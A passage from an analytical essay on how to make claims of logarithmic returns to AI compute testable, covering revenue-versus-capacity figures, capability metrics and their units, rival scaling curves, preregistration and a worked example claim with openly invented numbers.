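| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion |

Capacity grew 9.5-fold and revenue about tenfold, so revenue rose roughly in proportion to capacity. If intelligence were the logarithm of capacity, revenue would be exponential in intelligence, but not super-exponential. The exponent relating revenue to capacity was 1.00 between the first two years and 1.04 between the last two, but rounding could easily explain the difference.

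These figures are weak evidence about intelligence. Friar says the company's ability to serve customers tracks its compute. A company could produce the same table without ever improving its model if it bought ten times the servers and found ten times the customers. Revenue also differs from the "socioeconomic value" in Altman's claim.

Altman's pair of claims does have one consequence that no choice of scale can remove. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which is also how Ord uses the term. Let I stand for intelligence and V for value, and take I = ln(R). Then

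e^(kI) = R^k

so an exponential in intelligence is the same thing as a fixed power of resources. If V eventually overtakes e^(kI) for every k, it eventually overtakes R, R², R¹⁰ and every other fixed power of R. Intelligence has dropped out of the prediction, and what remains is a relation between resources and value, both of which have units.

For example, the first tenfold increase in resources could double value, the next could multiply it by 4, the next by 8, and so on.

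| Resources | Value | Value divided by resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,097,152 | 2.10 |

Each of the first three tenfold increases in resources multiplies value by less than ten, and each later one multiplies it by more than ten. Forethought notes that such returns would explain an industry with a few companies, each investing as much as it can.

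The example also shows that "eventually" makes the pair of claims untestable in practice, because a disappointing record of any length is compatible with super-exponential growth later. An investor who stopped after three steps would conclude that the pair was false, but value doesn't overtake the square of resources until the thirteenth tenfold increase, which no developer will reach. To make the pair testable, Altman would have to say how fast the exponent should rise and over what range. A constant exponent over that range, like the one in OpenAI's figures, would then count against his claims.

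### What a testable version has to state

To be testable, a claim of logarithmic returns needs a metric with a unit, a reason to treat equal steps on that metric as equal gains, and a measure of resources. It also needs to specify what stays fixed, the range over which it applies, and a margin of error. Testing it then requires rival curves to compare with the logarithmic one and a forecast made before the results are known.

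Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define a measure of capability precisely enough that anyone can calculate it from benchmark losses. They divide a system's loss on each benchmark in a frozen, published set by the lowest achievable loss. The measure starts at zero on a reference date and rises by one unit whenever the weighted geometric mean of these ratios falls by a factor of e (about 2.7).

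A definite unit still doesn't justify the scale's spacing. Jafari and colleagues divide loss by its irreducible minimum before taking the logarithm. Loss can't fall below that minimum, so their measure has a ceiling. On Hoffmann's figures, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is 1.15 times the minimum of 1.69, so no successor could gain more than 0.14 of a unit on that text. Subtracting the minimum instead would remove the ceiling, and Hoffmann's law would then give exactly logarithmic returns. Jafari and colleagues need a reason to prefer division, especially since they want to know whether capability could become infinite.

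They also state that their test for runaway growth gives the same answer under any order-preserving rescaling of the losses. This can't be right, because with a single benchmark, such a rescaling can replace capability with its logarithm. If capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a constant rate, so the quantity they propose to measure would fall from one to zero.

The purpose of a measurement can give a reason to choose one measure over another. Fogelson and colleagues discuss tests of how often a model misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times the damage each time, the expected harm rises by half. A regulator concerned with harm therefore has good reason to use expected harm instead of the rate of misbehaviour, whatever the shape of the resulting curve.

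Resources are simpler to measure in FLOP than in dollars because prices change. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent in July. On a plot of capability against price, that cut would move the same model by a factor of five, or 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. A claim in dollars therefore needs a date for the prices and a list of the costs it counts.

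The claim should also specify that the training method stays fixed. Krajewski and colleagues claim a simple law for benchmark accuracy only at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) treat the base model and its training in reasoning as separate technologies whose contributions multiply. They prove that if several such technologies each follow an S-curve and arrive one after another, the product grows exponentially at first, slows as they level off in turn, and then flattens. A curve drawn through successive frontier models may therefore reflect the arrival of new methods more than returns to any one method.

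Margins of error differ between models, since some have far more test results than others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, estimates each model's capability from its benchmark scores. It then recalculates the index for many random draws of those capabilities, so the result reflects their uncertainty. Researchers could recalculate a scaling slope the same way. But they should avoid another of the paper's methods, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that came on the market in the same month. If two of those models differed tenfold in training compute, this would shrink the capability gap the researchers wanted to measure.

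The forecast should come before the result. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* uses models trained with less compute to predict the pass rates of the model in the series trained with the most. Its predictions are based on either compute, or model size and data, or the probability the models assign to reference solutions. But researchers who already have that model's results can choose, even unintentionally, the method that predicts them best. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend preregistration, a remedy from the social sciences in which researchers publish their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis before they start.

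### Range and rival curves

A logarithm and a power law with a small exponent are especially hard to tell apart. The table compares a logarithm with a power law whose exponent is 0.05, the value in Kaplan's law if the score is 1 divided by the loss. Both curves start at 1 and have the same value again after the first tenfold increase.

| Resources | Logarithm | Power law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
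| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.122 | 1.122 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.244 | 1.259 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.366 | 1.413 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1.488 | 1.585 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 1.610 | 1.778 | 10% |

With a 2 per cent margin of error, researchers couldn't tell the power law from the logarithm after a hundredfold increase in compute, but easily could after a hundred-thousandfold one. If frontier compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the first increase will take about three years and the second seven or eight. The small gaps in score also correspond to large differences in the resources required. Doubling the initial score takes about a million times the resources under the power law and nearly 160 million times under the logarithm.

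Researchers in other fields also have difficulty telling scaling laws apart. In *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, Kirkley (2026) calculates how much data they need to choose between power laws relating a city's size to its output. About two decades of income data from 381 American metropolitan areas are enough to distinguish the competing laws, but with a single city, researchers would need millennia of observations. The calculation doesn't apply directly to AI, but it suggests that a few models from one developer are weak evidence for choosing one curve over another.

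*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) gives an example from toy programs that discover mathematical rules. By one standard criterion, the best-fitting curve for the 213 short runs was a stretched exponential in 49 per cent of cases, a straight line in 22 per cent, a power law in 16 per cent and a log-normal curve in 13 per cent. In all five long runs, a power law that levels off fitted best. The short runs ended before the levelling-off began, so they gave no information about where it would happen.

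METR's time horizons show how quickly a specific curve can be challenged. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. Their S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they caution that the two curves aren't directly comparable because they minimise different kinds of error.

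An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum where it is steepest. METR put o3, released seven weeks before that date, at 110 minutes, which implies a maximum of roughly four hours. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks in January and the new estimate was very uncertain, but a plateau at four hours now looks unlikely. Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own, but it was definite enough for new data to count against it.

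Flexible curves are harder to refute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists rival formulas for loss, including Hoffmann's law with its floor, an S-shaped curve between an upper and a lower limit, and a power law that can change its slope at several points. Each change of slope adds three adjustable constants. With enough constants, the curve can follow almost any data, so in Popper's terms it rules out very little.

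A curve that fits the data well can predict impossible scores outside it. Krakauer fitted S-curves to the rise of benchmark scores over time and got ceilings of 94 per cent for MMLU and 92 per cent for GPQA Diamond. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes, and recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model. Stating the range of the fit lets other researchers know where that model is meant to apply.

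### A complete claim

The following claim has all eight parts. The numbers are invented, but a developer could run the test.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Metric and unit | Log-odds of success on 2,000 unpublished problems, in logits |
| Reason for the spacing | Each logit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, 2.7 |
| Resource | Training compute in FLOP, including post-training |
| Held fixed | Model design, data mixture, 20 tokens per parameter, post-training method, harness, and one attempt of up to 10,000 tokens per problem |
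| Range | 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Rival curves | A Gompertz curve, and a straight line in percentage points |
| Margin of error | 8 percentage points at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Forecast | A score of 73 per cent at 10²⁴ FLOP, published before that model exists |

The claim is that each tenfold increase in training compute adds one logit to the model's success rate on these problems, over this range and under these conditions. Suppose the developer has already trained the three smallest models, and they scored 4.7, 11.9 and 26.9 per cent, exactly one logit apart. The rival curves in the next table pass through the lowest and highest of those scores.

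| Training compute | Logarithmic returns in log-odds | Gompertz curve | Straight line in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10²¹ | 11.9% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| 10²² | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 10²³ | 50.0% | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 73.1% | 56.8% | 49.0% |

The curves differ by at most four points for existing models, but by 16 to 24 points at 10²⁴ FLOP. A score below 65 per cent or above 81 would refute the claim. A score near 57 would also favour the Gompertz curve, and a score near 49 would favour the straight line. The range from 65 to 81 allows for eight points of error in either direction. About six of those points come from the limited number of problems, and the rest allow for variation between training runs.

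The largest run would take about 280,000 processor-hours at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate assumed above for Microsoft's processors. That is a small fraction of what Microsoft used for MAI-2 Base, so cost is no obstacle for a leading developer.

To limit Duhem's problem, the developer and its critics should agree before the run which faults would void the test. Leaked problems or a crashed training run might count, but a general suspicion that the data could have been better would not. After a score of 73 per cent, someone could still argue that the problems don't measure intelligence, or that returns change beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute would need a separate claim with its own slope.

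### The candidate metrics compared

Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off that often arises in choosing a metric. METR ties its estimates of ability to human working time, much as the Lexile Framework ties reading ability to an outside standard, and this makes the results easier to interpret. Epoch AI doesn't tie its index to any outside quantity, so the index can combine many kinds of benchmark, but an index point means less to a reader. The functional forms in the table relate each metric to training compute unless otherwise noted.

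| Metric | Unit | Ceiling | Observed functional form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Nats or bits per token or byte | A floor of unknown height | Power law falling towards the floor | Misses gains from reasoning and post-training |
| Benchmark score | Percentage of tasks solved | 100%, or less if questions are faulty | Often an S-curve in the logarithm of compute | Saturates |
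| Log-odds of a benchmark score | Logit | None | Straight in the logarithm of compute if the S-curve is logistic | Magnifies errors near 0 and 100% |
| Weighted index | Index point | 100 | Depends on the tests and weights | Changes when the publisher replaces tests |
| Estimated ability, as in the Epoch index | Set by convention | None, but needs ever harder tests | Roughly straight in the logarithm of compute | Spacing depends on an assumed logistic curve |
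| Game rating | Elo point | Perfect play | Straight in the logarithm of compute, which is a power law in strength | Applies only to contests |
| Rarity among people | Level, on a logarithmic scale | 9.9 with a base of 10 | Not established | Rare skills aren't always hard |
| C-test ability | Bits of description | None in principle | Not established | Few sequences, all of one type |
| Time horizon | Minutes of skilled human work | None in principle, but METR's tasks are unreliable above 16 hours | Power law, possibly flattening | Too few long tasks, and sensitive to cheating |
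| Revenue | Dollars a year | None fixed | Roughly proportional to OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | Depends on prices, rivals and the number of customers |
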